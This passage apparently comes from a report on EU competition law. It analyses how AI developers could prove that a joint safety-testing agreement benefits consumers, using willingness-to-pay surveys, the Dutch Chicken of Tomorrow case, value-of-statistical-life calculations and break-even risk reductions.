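Even if the three developers can show how far their agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe, they must also show that their customers value the lower risk more than getting new models three months earlier. Economists compare such different benefits by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up for a benefit. A customer who would pay €10 for the lower risk and €6 to avoid the delay is better off with the agreement. The developers could try to estimate these amounts with a survey.

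### Three kinds of consumer benefit

In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes three kinds of benefit from sustainability agreements. A use value benefit comes from using the product, as when organically grown vegetables taste better. A non-use value benefit arises when customers care about a product's effect on others, as when they pay more for a washing liquid that cleans no better but pollutes water less. A collective benefit does not depend on whether customers care about it. An example is the cleaner air that drivers and everyone else breathe if fuel pollutes less.

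Joint safety tests could bring use, non-use and collective benefits. A model that leaks fewer passwords has a higher use value. A customer who is glad that strangers are less likely to die gets a non-use benefit. The reduction in the customer's own risk of dying in a catastrophe is closest to a collective benefit, because people who never buy the model are also safer.

The Commission names customer surveys as a way to measure non-use value. It also accepts evidence of willingness to pay where customers underrate a future improvement because they notice the higher price first. For collective benefits, it neither recommends surveys nor rules them out. Customers may refuse to pay for a collective benefit even if they value it, because they will get it anyway if others pay.

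Only the customers' share of a collective benefit counts. One reason, according to the European Union's *Out-of-Market Efficiencies in Competition Enforcement* (2023), a note to the OECD, is that competition authorities have neither the expertise nor the democratic mandate to weigh every benefit to society. People who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton, for example, rarely live where the cotton grows, so cleaner water there counts only as far as they would pay for it. AI customers would share in the lower risk wherever they live, but the developers could count everyone else's safety only as far as their customers would pay for it.

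Firms may combine the three kinds of benefit, but they cannot count the same benefit twice. A customer who would pay €10 for a lower risk of catastrophe may be thinking of both their own safety and other people's. If so, the developers could not add a separate amount for the collective benefit.

The Commission warns that people's answers to hypothetical questions can differ from what they do in shops. A survey should therefore give appropriate context, and its questions should account for social norms and for customers' knowledge, habits and expectations of how others will behave. Firms have to produce evidence of customers' *actual* preferences and should not substitute their own. They do not have to show that every customer gains, because the test is the overall effect on customers.

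The guidelines do not require a particular type of survey. Copenhagen Economics' *Clearing the air?* suggests that firms may have brought few sustainability agreements to the authorities partly because they are unsure how to substantiate the benefits. But the Netherlands had a detailed case in 2014.

### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In 2013, Dutch supermarkets and the poultry industry agreed on minimum standards for animal welfare and the environment, called "Chicken of Tomorrow". Supermarkets would stop selling chicken that did not meet them. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, had to consider whether consumers would gain on balance, which is also a condition for an exemption under Dutch law. *Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'* (Mulder, Zomer and colleagues, 2014) worked out the costs and benefits for the authority.

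The new standards would add 22.2 cents to the cost of each kilogram of live chicken. Breast fillet makes up 16% of a chicken's weight, and supermarkets sell 95% of it, so the extra cost would be 22.2 cents ÷ 0.16 ÷ 0.95, or about €1.46 per kilogram of fillet. The researchers assumed that consumers would pay the full €1.46.

The estimate of the benefit came from a survey of 1,603 households from an online panel, in which older and better-educated people were overrepresented. Respondents first read about how farmers keep chickens, because many people know little about this and imagine better conditions than the real ones. They learned, for example, that more than half of regular chickens have moderate to severe trouble moving.

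The researchers then measured willingness to pay in two ways. In *contingent valuation*, people state directly what they would pay. The researchers told respondents that regular chicken cost €4 per 500 grams and asked for the most they would pay for the same amount of Chicken of Tomorrow.

In a *choice experiment*, people choose between products, and the researchers infer what each feature is worth to them. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Valuing Sustainability?* gives a simple example. One chicken lives 40 days, shares a square metre with 20 others and costs €8 per kilogram. Another lives 45 days, shares a square metre with 18 others and costs €10. Someone who picks the second is willing to pay at least €2 more per kilogram for the better conditions. In the actual survey, each respondent made 15 choices between two chickens that differed in up to seven features, including price. They could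 also decline both, and the researchers reminded them each time to think of their budget.

A statistical model then gave each feature a weight according to how strongly it affected people's choices. Dividing that weight by the weight of one euro in price turns it into money. Outdoor access had a weight of 0.625 and a euro had a weight of 0.284, so outdoor access was worth 0.625 ÷ 0.284 = €2.20 per 500 grams. An extra day of life was worth 2.3 cents, and one chicken fewer per square metre was worth 11.2 cents. Chicken of Tomorrow would live five days longer than regular chicken, with two fewer birds per square metre. The improvement was therefore worth

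5 × €0.023 + 2 × €0.112 ≈ €0.34 per 500 grams,

or €0.68 per kilogram.

Lower emissions of ammonia and fine dust added €0.14, which the researchers calculated from standard pollution values, not from the survey. Lower antibiotic use added nothing because farmers had already cut it below the agreement's target. The total benefit was €0.82 per kilogram, leaving consumers €0.64 worse off.

Mulder and colleagues also calculated the result in three other ways:

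| Method | Animal welfare, € per kg | All benefits, € per kg | Benefits minus cost, € per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice experiment | 0.68 | 0.82 | −0.64 |
| Choice experiment, without the option to decline both | 0.92 | 1.06 | −0.40 |
| Contingent valuation, all answers | 0.25 | 0.39 | −1.07 |
| Contingent valuation, without answers of zero | 0.77 | 0.91 | −0.55 |

In *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*, the Dutch competition authority (ACM) concluded that consumers would pay more for animal welfare, but not enough for the proposed measures, and that removing regular chicken from the shelves went too far. Leaving out people who answered zero tripled the estimate from contingent valuation, but ACM did not have to decide which method was best because consumers lost out under all of them.

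AI developers who copied this survey would have to ask people to value the reduction in risk itself. The Dutch respondents valued days of life and space, not the chickens' health, which experts expected to improve only slightly, if at all. Customers asked what they would pay for "joint safety tests" might likewise imagine that the tests achieve far more than they do.

The respondents also never chose between chickens exactly like those in the agreement. They were offered lifespans of 40, 60 and 80 days, and the researchers assumed that each extra day was worth the same. That assumption is reasonable for a few days of a chicken's life, but much less reasonable for small probabilities.

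A survey can show that customers value an improvement, but not whether competition would have produced it without an agreement. According to ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*, welfare standards in supermarkets eventually exceeded those planned for the Chicken of Tomorrow, without the agreement. The market share of chicken with independent labels almost doubled between 2014 and 2018.

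### What people say and what they buy

The Dutch survey also covered a chicken that shops already sold, with one star from an animal welfare label. In the choice experiment, respondents valued it at €5.99 more per 500 grams than regular chicken. Shops charged only €1.50 more for it, yet few people bought it. When asked directly how much more they would pay, the same respondents said €0.86 on average, a seventh of the estimate from the choice experiment.

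Mulder and colleagues preferred the choice experiment because choosing between products resembles shopping, and earlier research suggested that people exaggerate less in such experiments. For the one-star chicken, however, the direct question gave the more believable answer. The researchers argued that any exaggeration would be systematic and so would not affect the difference in willingness to pay between two kinds of chicken. That is true if people add the same amount to every answer, but if they double every answer, the difference doubles too.

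Even if consumers exaggerated what they would pay in the Chicken of Tomorrow case, this did not change the outcome, because the amounts they stated were still less than the extra cost to them. The AI developers need their survey to show that consumers would benefit overall, so an authority would have good reason to suspect that their result depends on exaggeration.

Researchers can check the amounts people say they would pay against what they actually buy. *Combining Stated and Revealed Preferences for Valuing Attributes* does this for organic chicken, partly because survey answers may be biased when nobody has to pay. The developers could not do the same for catastrophic risk, because no one sells two versions of an AI model that differ only in their chance of causing a catastrophe.

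### Reflective willingness to pay

Shoppers may have ignored the one-star chicken because they were in a hurry, not because they cared little about animal welfare. Inderst and Thomas (2022), in *Reflective Willingness to Pay*, argue that purchases are an incomplete guide to what people want. Someone doing the weekly shopping may look mainly at prices, especially during a promotion. Buyers can easily overlook benefits to other people or the environment because they do not feel them directly, and because those benefits may be uncertain or far in the future.

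Inderst, an economist, and Thomas, a competition lawyer, therefore propose also measuring what people would pay after receiving information and having time to think. A survey could vary how much information and time people get and record how their answers change. Their argument fits catastrophic AI risk well, since few people consider that risk when they subscribe to a chatbot.

Critics could object that this replaces customers' actual preferences with preferences that somebody thinks they ought to have. Inderst and Thomas critically assess such "laundering" of preferences in *The Scope and Limitations of Incorporating Externalities in Competition Analysis* (2021). In their 2022 paper, they regard considered answers and purchases as equally genuine, and do not want a weak survey to override solid purchase data automatically.

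But if both answers are equally genuine, an authority needs a reason to prefer the considered one. Inderst and Thomas find a reason in the EU treaties, particularly Article 11 TFEU, which requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into all its policies. Article 11 does not mention AI. The developers could instead cite Article 168, which requires a high level of human health protection in all EU policies, but it is a less obvious basis for a claim about AI catastrophe.

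A simpler reason to inform people first is that they cannot value a reduction in risk without knowing what it is. The law often assumes that informed choices are better, for example when it requires health warnings on cigarettes. The objection is also weaker where there are no purchases for the survey to override.

The greater danger with AI is that whoever writes the information given to respondents largely determines their answers. Experts broadly agree on how farmers keep chickens, but not on the chance of an AI catastrophe. Respondents who read only the specialists' forecasts would probably offer more than those who read only the superforecasters'. The developers could give different groups different forecasts and report all the results. They should also explain what people lose by waiting, such as earlier help with medical research, which might make respondents less willing to accept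 the delay.

People's answers also depend on what others do. In the Dutch survey, respondents would pay €0.75 more per 500 grams for a type of chicken if many other people bought it. *Sustainability Agreements and Social Norms* (Inderst, Rhiel and Thomas, 2022) reanalyses the data and argues that an agreement can raise willingness to pay by changing what people regard as normal. If so, a survey that assumes everyone else still buys the old product would underestimate the benefit.

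Customers also have a practical reason to care whether others pay for safer AI, because one customer paying alone hardly changes the risk. The survey should therefore ask what delay customers would accept if it applied to everyone who buys from the three developers.

### Small probabilities

Even well-informed people find it hard to put a price on a very small change in risk. In theory, a reduction ten times as large should be worth nearly ten times as much, if the payment is small compared with a person's income. If people offer about the same for both, their answers may reflect general support for safety and be a poor measure of what a particular reduction is worth.

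A 1999 study by James Hammitt and John Graham, listed in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Decision-Making and Valuation for Environmental Policy*, tested whether the amount people say they would pay for a lower health risk varies enough with the size of the reduction. Hammitt and Graham reviewed earlier surveys and found that most were poorly designed to detect whether it does. When they repeated a recently published survey whose results had looked plausible, the amounts people gave varied far too little with the size of the reduction.

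Hammitt and Graham also ran their own telephone surveys with two kinds of test. An internal test compares the same person's answers about a small and a large risk reduction, while an external test compares answers from different people. The external test is harder to pass because respondents cannot adjust one answer to fit the other. Overall, willingness to pay rose too little as the reduction grew.

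When developers convert survey answers into a benefit, the result can depend heavily on which answer they scale from. Suppose one group of customers would pay €10 on average to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and another group would pay €15 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000. The developers want to value a reduction of 6 in 100,000. Scaling up from the first group gives 6 × €10 = €60 per customer, while scaling down from the second gives 0.6 × €15 = €9. If the delay costs each customer €30, the agreement passes under the first estimate and fails under the second.

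The developers could avoid scaling an answer about a different-sized risk reduction by asking customers directly what they would pay for a reduction of 6 in 100,000. But if customers would give much the same answer for 1 or 60 in 100,000, their answers don't measure the value of this reduction.

Hammitt and Graham worked with Phaedra Corso on visual aids to make small risks easier to grasp, and EPA's *Proceedings for Session 1* (1999) include their preliminary results. For example, a grid of 100,000 squares with six coloured in may mean more to people than the number alone.

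Such aids do not always make willingness to pay proportional to the reduction in risk. *How Much Will People Pay for Longevity* (Krupnick, 2001) reports on a survey of 930 people aged 40 to 75 in Hamilton, Ontario, who answered on a computer with visual and audio aids. The value of a statistical life (what people would pay per death prevented) ranged from about C$1.2 million to C$3.8 million, depending on the size of the reduction. It would have been the same for every reduction if willingness to pay had been proportional. The gap between the two figures would arise if, for instance, people were willing to pay only about 1.6 times as much for a reduction five times as large.

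Consistency checks can at least reveal the problem. Researchers can ask respondents which of two risks is larger before asking about payment, include a choice in which one option is both safer and cheaper, and offer different groups risk reductions of different sizes. They should decide in advance how to treat respondents who fail a check. Excluding them may make the remaining answers look better, but those who pass may be better with numbers than the average customer and may have different preferences.

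Respondents may also replace the survey's figures with their own without saying so. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is impossible may offer nothing, however large the stated reduction in risk, while someone who expects one within ten years may offer a lot. Researchers can point to statistics to support figures on car accidents, but a respondent who rejects the figures on AI may be as well informed as the person who wrote them. The public's answers on extinction risk in the 2022 tournament depended heavily on the wording, which suggests that many people have no stable figure in mind.

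### Existing evidence on AI safety

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that people would be willing to give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of human extinction from AI. The figure comes from an economic model rather than a survey. It depends on assumptions about how a representative person values consumption and survival, and on the assumption that AI brings lasting prosperity if the catastrophe does not happen.

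An authority could easily challenge the model as evidence for the exemption, because the Commission wants customers' actual preferences. The model also estimates the value of completely removing a large risk, whereas the three developers claim a small reduction in an uncertain one. It could illustrate why people might care about extinction, but it cannot show what the developers' customers would give up for joint tests.

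Opinion polls do not measure willingness to pay. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a daily survey that asks whether people support further development of AI, but a person can have doubts about AI and still be unwilling to wait three months for a better model.

In the survey, people who were more willing to take risks supported AI development more strongly, by about 0.2 points on the survey's support scale for each extra point of risk willingness, which was measured from 0 to 10. If paying customers are more comfortable with risk than the general public, which is plausible but would need checking, a survey of the public would overstate what customers would pay for safety.

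### What the developers would have to ask

The developers would need their own survey, because a general survey on AI safety would not describe their agreement. They should start with their customers in the EU, including businesses, since a company that builds a product on one of their models is also a consumer under the guidelines. The company's manager can estimate what a three-month delay would cost it, but the manager's wish to avoid dying is personal and is not part of the company's willingness to pay. The developers would therefore have to report the results for households and businesses separately before combining them.

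The description of the agreement should state what the tests cover, how long customers wait, and how uncertain the benefit is. It should express the risk reduction as a change in the respondent's own chance of dying. If the agreement lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6 in 100,000, and a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the population, an average person's risk of death falls by 6 in a million. Respondents who thought they were buying the larger reduction would overstate the benefit. The description should also say how many other people would be safer, so that researchers can vary that number and see how much concern for others affects the answers.

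A choice experiment would suit the agreement better than a direct question, since customers would mostly pay by waiting. Respondents could choose between these two offers, on the understanding that the same offer would apply to every customer of the three developers:

| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| New model available | Now | In three months |
| Monthly price | €20 | €20 |
| Joint tests and repairs | No | Yes |
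| Your chance of dying in an AI catastrophe | 100 in a million | 94 in a million |

Researchers could vary the delay, price and risk across many such questions to estimate how much money customers would want in return for waiting and how much they would pay for the lower risk. They should leave any mention of the joint tests out of some versions, because the word "tests" may make an offer sound safer. One group of customers should see a risk reduction of 6 in a million and another a reduction of 60 in a million. If the second group would pay hardly any more than the first, the developers should not use the survey to put a monetary value on their agreement.

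An independent institute should write the questions, test them on a small group, and publish the analysis plan before it sees the main results. It could also invite the Commission to comment on a draft, though the Commission need not reply. This would protect the developers against the charge that they chose wording or a statistical method to suit themselves. But even an excellent survey could not prove that the agreement lowers the risk, because respondents would be valuing a reduction of 6 in a million that they had been told to assume.

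Customers can put a price on waiting for a better model much better than on a slightly lower risk of catastrophe. They know which tasks they want the model for, and the developers can compare their answers with what people pay for early access to other software. In a case about a restriction by object, the authority may have no estimate of the harm, so the price customers put on waiting could be the survey's most useful result. If customers would accept €2 as compensation for a three-month wait, the developers need to prove a far smaller safety benefit than if customers would want €50.

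## Calculating expected losses and the break-even risk reduction

Customers may be unable to put a price on a risk reduction of a few in a million, but the three developers do not have to ask them. They can calculate the benefit from values that governments and economists already use:

benefit = Δp × (people killed × value of a statistical life + other losses).

The part in brackets is the loss if the catastrophe happens. Multiplying it by the probability of the catastrophe gives the expected loss. The benefit of the agreement is how much it lowers the expected loss.

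### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay €40 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay €4 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then €4 million, although none of them would agree to die for that sum.

Economists define the value as the rate at which a person trades money for risk, which Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, writes as a formula. Someone with wealth *w* and a chance π of dying has an expected utility of (1 − π) × u(*w*), where u(*w*) is the satisfaction the money brings if the person lives. If π rises slightly, *w* has to rise too, or the person is worse off. When π is small, the extra money needed per unit of risk is

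value of a statistical life ≈ u(*w*) ÷ u′(*w*),

where u′(*w*) is the satisfaction from one more euro. An extra euro means less to rich people, so they will give up more money for the same safety.

US government agencies routinely value a life at about $10 million (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). European estimates are about half as high (Chevalier, 2025, *Existential AI risk*).

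### Washing machines and coal plants

Competition authorities have previously multiplied a physical harm by a price from an outside source. Washing machine makers with about 95% of the market agreed to stop making or importing the least efficient machines, which made up 10–11% of sales, and notified the agreement to the Commission through their trade association, CECED. The Commission considered the agreement a restriction by object but exempted it in 2000.

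The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000) gives CECED's forecast of how much less pollution there would be by 2010, and a price for each pollutant. The last column multiplies the two:

| Pollutant | Reduction, tonnes | Price per tonne | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 3.5 million | €41–61 | €144–214 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 17,000 | €4,000–7,000 | €68–119 million |
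| Nitrous oxide | 6,000 | €3,000–5,000 | €18–30 million |

The European Commission concluded, on what it called reasonable assumptions, that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying better machines. It added that these benefits would give consumers a fair share even if the buyers themselves gained nothing. The buyers would also gain, because lower electricity bills would pay back the higher price within 9 to 40 months.

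The Dutch competition authority used the same method in 2013 and reached the opposite result. Energy companies wanted to close five coal plants from the 1980s, about a tenth of the country's generating capacity, as part of a national energy agreement. In an informal opinion, ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt*, the authority estimated the yearly benefits from 2016 to 2021:

| Pollutant | Reduction per year, kg | Price per kg | Value per year |
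|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine particles | 0.1 million | €44.30 | €4.4 million |

The benefits come to about €30 million a year. The closures would raise the wholesale price of electricity by about 0.9%, costing Dutch users €75 million a year. Over the six years, users would pay €450 million for benefits worth €180 million. There would be no benefits after 2021, because the plants would have closed by then anyway.

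The table omits carbon dioxide emissions, which the closures would also have cut by 4.7 million tonnes a year. Valuing that cut at just under €10 a tonne would have closed the gap between benefits and costs. The lowest price used in the washing machine case was much higher, at €41. But ACM gave the reduction no value, because under the EU's emissions trading system other companies could use the allowances that the closed plants no longer needed. The outcome therefore depended on leakage of this kind, which could also cancel out the benefit of an AI safety agreement.

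The energy companies disputed the fuel prices, pollution prices and closing dates in the calculation. ACM replied that these uncertainties could favour either side, and that it could not resolve them in favour of firms that have to prove their case. After further criticism, a member of ACM's board explained in its *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market* that ACM had not carried out a full social cost-benefit analysis or judged whether the closures were desirable for society.

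Pollution was much easier to price than catastrophic AI risk. Engineers know how much a coal plant emits, and without the agreement it would certainly have kept emitting. The prices came from studies written for other purposes. Two of the pollutants were subject to national ceilings, so each kilogram avoided saved the cost of cutting a kilogram elsewhere, and the authority could use that saving instead of valuing the health effects.

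The price for fine particles is the developers' closest precedent because it reflects effects on health and life expectancy. But researchers can compare death rates in places with clean and dirty air, while nobody has records that link faults in AI models to mass deaths.

### The calculation for the three developers

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the three-month delay costs EU consumers €6 billion. A catastrophe would kill 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of its population. At €4 million each, the loss is

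45 million × €4 million = €180 trillion.

Whether the agreement is worth its cost then depends on Δp:

| Risk reduction (Δp) | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | €180 million | −€5.8 billion |
| 2 in 100,000 | €3.6 billion | −€2.4 billion |
| 1 in 30,000 | €6 billion | 0 |
| 6 in 100,000 | €10.8 billion | €4.8 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | €180 billion | €174 billion |

In the earlier example of testing and repairs, Δp was 6 in 100,000 without leakage, so the agreement would pass. If the delay increased the risk from other companies by a tenth, Δp would be 2 in 100,000 and the agreement would fail.

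The delay costs about €13 per person across 450 million people. If Δp is 1 in 30,000 and a catastrophe kills one person in ten, each person's risk of death falls by 1 in 300,000. At €4 million per life, that reduction is also worth about €13 per person.

Losses other than deaths add little to the total for a catastrophe on this scale. If it also destroyed €9 trillion of output, the total loss would rise by only 5%. For a smaller disaster, these other losses can make up nearly all of the total. A disaster that kills 50 people and does €100 billion of damage causes a loss of €100.2 billion, of which the deaths account for €0.2 billion. Forecasters consider a disaster of roughly that size far more likely than a catastrophe, but the agreement would have to lower its probability by about 6 percentage points to be worth €6 billion.

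The developers also have to decide whose deaths to count. The European Commission counted benefits to society as a whole in the washing machine case, but its 2023 guidelines count only the customers' share. If 90 million of the 450 million people are customers, 9 million of the dead would be customers, and the loss would fall to €36 trillion. If those customers bear the whole cost of the delay, Δp would have to be at least 1 in 6,000.

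A delay can also lead to more deaths. Jones found in earlier work that people should accept relatively large risks from AI if it also reduces mortality. Suppose the new models would help doctors save 1,000 people in the EU each year. A three-month delay would then lead to 250 more deaths, valued at €1 billion, and the required Δp would rise to about 1 in 26,000. Developers who advertise their models' medical uses would find it hard to justify leaving these deaths out of the calculation.

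Early evidence on what customers lose comes from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which models a single AI laboratory. It finds that slowing research delays both better models and the computing power that the laboratory could use to serve customers once it has finished developing them. The laboratory could instead move computing power from customers to safety research without delaying any new capability. In the main scenario, customers give up services worth about two months of the 18-month development period, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. An authority could use this result to ask whether a delay is indispensable.

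*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a policy that reduces the value to customers of five years of services by 13% and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. It reports these two effects separately and does not convert one into the other. The conversion would hardly matter here, because a risk reduction this large would justify the policy at almost any value of life. But a court would first have to accept the risk figures, which come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

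### Break-even analysis

The developers can also turn the calculation round and ask how large Δp has to be. The break-even risk reduction is the smallest Δp at which the benefit equals the cost to consumers:

break-even Δp = €6 billion ÷ €180 trillion ≈ 1 in 30,000.

The US Department of Homeland Security has used this method for counter-terrorism rules. It can estimate what a security measure costs and how much harm an attack would do, but it cannot reliably estimate how many attacks the measure will prevent. It therefore works out how many the measure would need to prevent to break even. For example, if a measure costs $200 million a year and an attack would do $5 billion of harm, including deaths, the measure would need to prevent one attack every 25 years. Officials then judge whether that is plausible, and critics can see what they have to dispute.

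This means a court only has to decide whether Δp is at least 1 in 30,000, which can be much easier than estimating Δp itself. If one expert puts Δp at 1 in 5,000 and another at 1 in 20,000, the court does not have to choose between them, because the agreement passes either way. If the second expert instead says 1 in 500,000, the court has to choose, and the developers lose if it cannot.

The developers therefore still bear the burden of proof. A US agency can publish the break-even figure and use its own judgment about whether it is reached, but the developers have to prove that their agreement reaches it. They must also prove the figures used to calculate it. If the delay costs twice as much and a life is valued at half as much, the break-even risk reduction rises from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 7,500.

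Forecasts of the total risk show how demanding the break-even point is. The median expert in the 2026 survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% if progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. Spread evenly over the period, those are about 0.22% and 0.018% a year. If customers use the repaired models for a year before newer ones replace them, the agreement would have to remove about 1.5% of that year's risk to break even under rapid progress, or about 19% under slow progress. A court might believe that joint tests by three leading developers remove 1.5% of the risk, but it would need much better evidence to believe that they remove 19%.

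### Jones on spending against extinction

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is by the Stanford economist Jones, who asks how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. He starts with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit that risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

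His main scenario rests on these assumptions:

- Without any spending, there is a 1% chance of extinction, which arises once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best spending level falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5% or if a life is valued at $5 million, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

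Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, such as an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

The simulations that came out at zero are the most relevant to a court, because they show when safety measures are not worth their cost. Jones derives an approximate test, under which spending is worthwhile only if

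effectiveness × years × willingness to pay > 1.

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. Willingness to pay is the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main scenario, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. With an initial risk of 0.1%, it is 0.3, and the best policy is to spend nothing. Spending breaks even at an initial risk of about 0.33% over ten years. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, so on that view the ten-year risk is probably too low to justify spending.

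The developers could cite Jones to show that ordinary values of life justify large sacrifices for small reductions in risk. They could not use the paper to prove that their own agreement works, because Jones assumes how effective spending is. Nobody knows the true figure, so the simulations let it range from 0% to 99%. Lashkari adds that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so the cost of safety is hard to separate from the benefits of AI that people give up.

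Two other replies concern the risk itself. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and does not examine whether it would have any incentive to. In *i think we will be ok*, Gans argues that because AI is so valuable to people, they are not slowing it down, and that an AI would have no reason to kill people who value it too much to threaten it. This argument would be reassuring only about an AI that acts in self-defence. It would not make an engineered virus less likely, and Gans agrees that malicious people using AI are a significant risk.

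### Small risks and mass death

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks to individuals, so it might not apply to an event that kills millions. The €180 trillion in the example is roughly ten times the EU's annual output, which is more than anyone could pay to prevent a loss.

But the developers claim to remove only part of the loss. At the break-even point, the agreement lowers each person's risk by 1 in 300,000, and people make choices about risks of that size all the time. The method would no longer work if the agreement lowered the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Each person's risk would fall by 1 in 100, and the formula would value that reduction at €40,000, which is more than many people could afford to pay.

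It is harder to say whether 45 million deaths at once are as bad as 45 million separate deaths. Chevalier looks at what governments actually spend to prevent a shared disaster. By her rough estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion on defence against asteroids and thereby lowered the chance that one would wipe out its population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people, that is

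$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $0.75 million per life,

a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach implies. Spending in Europe is similarly low compared with its own values of life. If the developers had to value each life at €0.4 million instead of €4 million, their break-even point would rise to 1 in 3,000.

Chevalier considers that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find such low probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave the spending to others, since everyone benefits from a deflected asteroid. The last two explanations seem more likely. In a 2023 poll, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so the budget may be a poor measure of what the public would pay. One reason to value deaths in a catastrophe more highly is that the survivors would lose doctors, engineers and perhaps a working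 government. A court could reasonably use the standard value and check whether using a tenth of it changes the result.

### Tiny probabilities

When the loss is this large, even an absurd claim can appear to justify a restriction. Suppose three chemical companies agree to delay a cheaper solvent, and the delay costs consumers €60 million. The companies claim the solvent has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that kills 45 million people. The delay would break even if it lowered that chance by 1 in 3 million, and nobody could prove that it did not.

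The burden of proof is a good safeguard here, because the companies would have trouble ruling out that the delay *raises* the risk by 1 in 3 million, perhaps by keeping an older, more toxic solvent in use at factories. If the evidence cannot distinguish a small reduction in risk from a small increase, the companies have not proved the expected benefit, however many lives are at stake.

The fair share condition in Article 101(3) also limits the loss the developers can count. They can include people other than their customers, including future generations, only as far as their customers would pay to protect them. If they could count all 8 billion people alive, and a catastrophe would kill everyone, a Δp of about 1 in 5 million would be enough to justify a €6 billion delay. Counting future generations would lower the threshold further. When Jones gives weight to one future generation as large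 as the present one, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

### When the expected loss has no limit

An expected-loss calculation can also fail because the worst outcomes dominate it. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing €1 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing €10 billion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing €100 billion, and so on. Each outcome adds €10 million to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as the list continues. Statisticians say such a distribution has a fat tail. If the probability fell by a factor of 100 at each step instead of 10, the outcomes would add €10 million, €1 million, €0.1 million and so on, and the total would never exceed about €11 million.

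The economist Martin Weitzman applied this idea to climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), he argues that fat tails arise when people do not know how the underlying system works. New data help, but not enough to rule out extreme damage. Under his "dismal theorem", society's expected loss from such events can then be indefinitely large. Nordhaus (2010) explains that standard cost-benefit analysis no longer works in that case, but stresses that the theorem holds only under limited conditions about uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular mathematics.

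Catastrophic AI risk fits the basic idea well, because experts disagree even about how a catastrophe would happen. An infinite expected loss would make the developers' calculation impossible, because they have to subtract the expected loss with the agreement from the expected loss without it. If both are infinite, the difference is undefined, and the calculation can't show whether the agreement is useful or harmful.

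The number of customers limits the possible loss, but the worst catastrophes can still account for much of the expected loss. Suppose an event that kills everyone in the EU is a tenth as likely as one that kills 45 million people. It kills ten times as many, so including it doubles the expected loss. The developers should therefore calculate the benefit separately for catastrophes of different sizes. If the agreement passes only when the worst catastrophe is included, the court will know that it has to examine the probability of that catastrophe.

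### Several catastrophes at once

An agreement whose benefits exceed its costs when assessed alone may still not be worth making when society faces other dangers too. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe it faces, even if averting each one alone would bring more benefit than cost. Their examples of possible catastrophes include nuclear terrorism, engineered viruses and climate change.

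One reason is that people can spend their money only once. A household might be willing to give up a tenth of its income to avert any one of ten catastrophes, but it could not do so for all ten, and it would miss each further euro more after paying to avert the first few. The value of averting one catastrophe also depends on the risk of the others. If there is a 20% chance that a pandemic kills the same people first, protecting them from an AI catastrophe is worth about 20% less.

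A single delay that costs €13 per person puts negligible strain on household budgets. The strain could become serious if every industry with a conceivable catastrophe made its own agreement, or if AI developers delayed one model after another. Article 101(3) has no mechanism for counting the combined cost to consumers, since an authority assesses each agreement separately. The developers can at least add up the costs of their own delays. If they expect to hold back four models a year, they should compare the combined cost of about €53 per person with the combined reduction in risk, and check whether the fourth delay reduces the risk any further.
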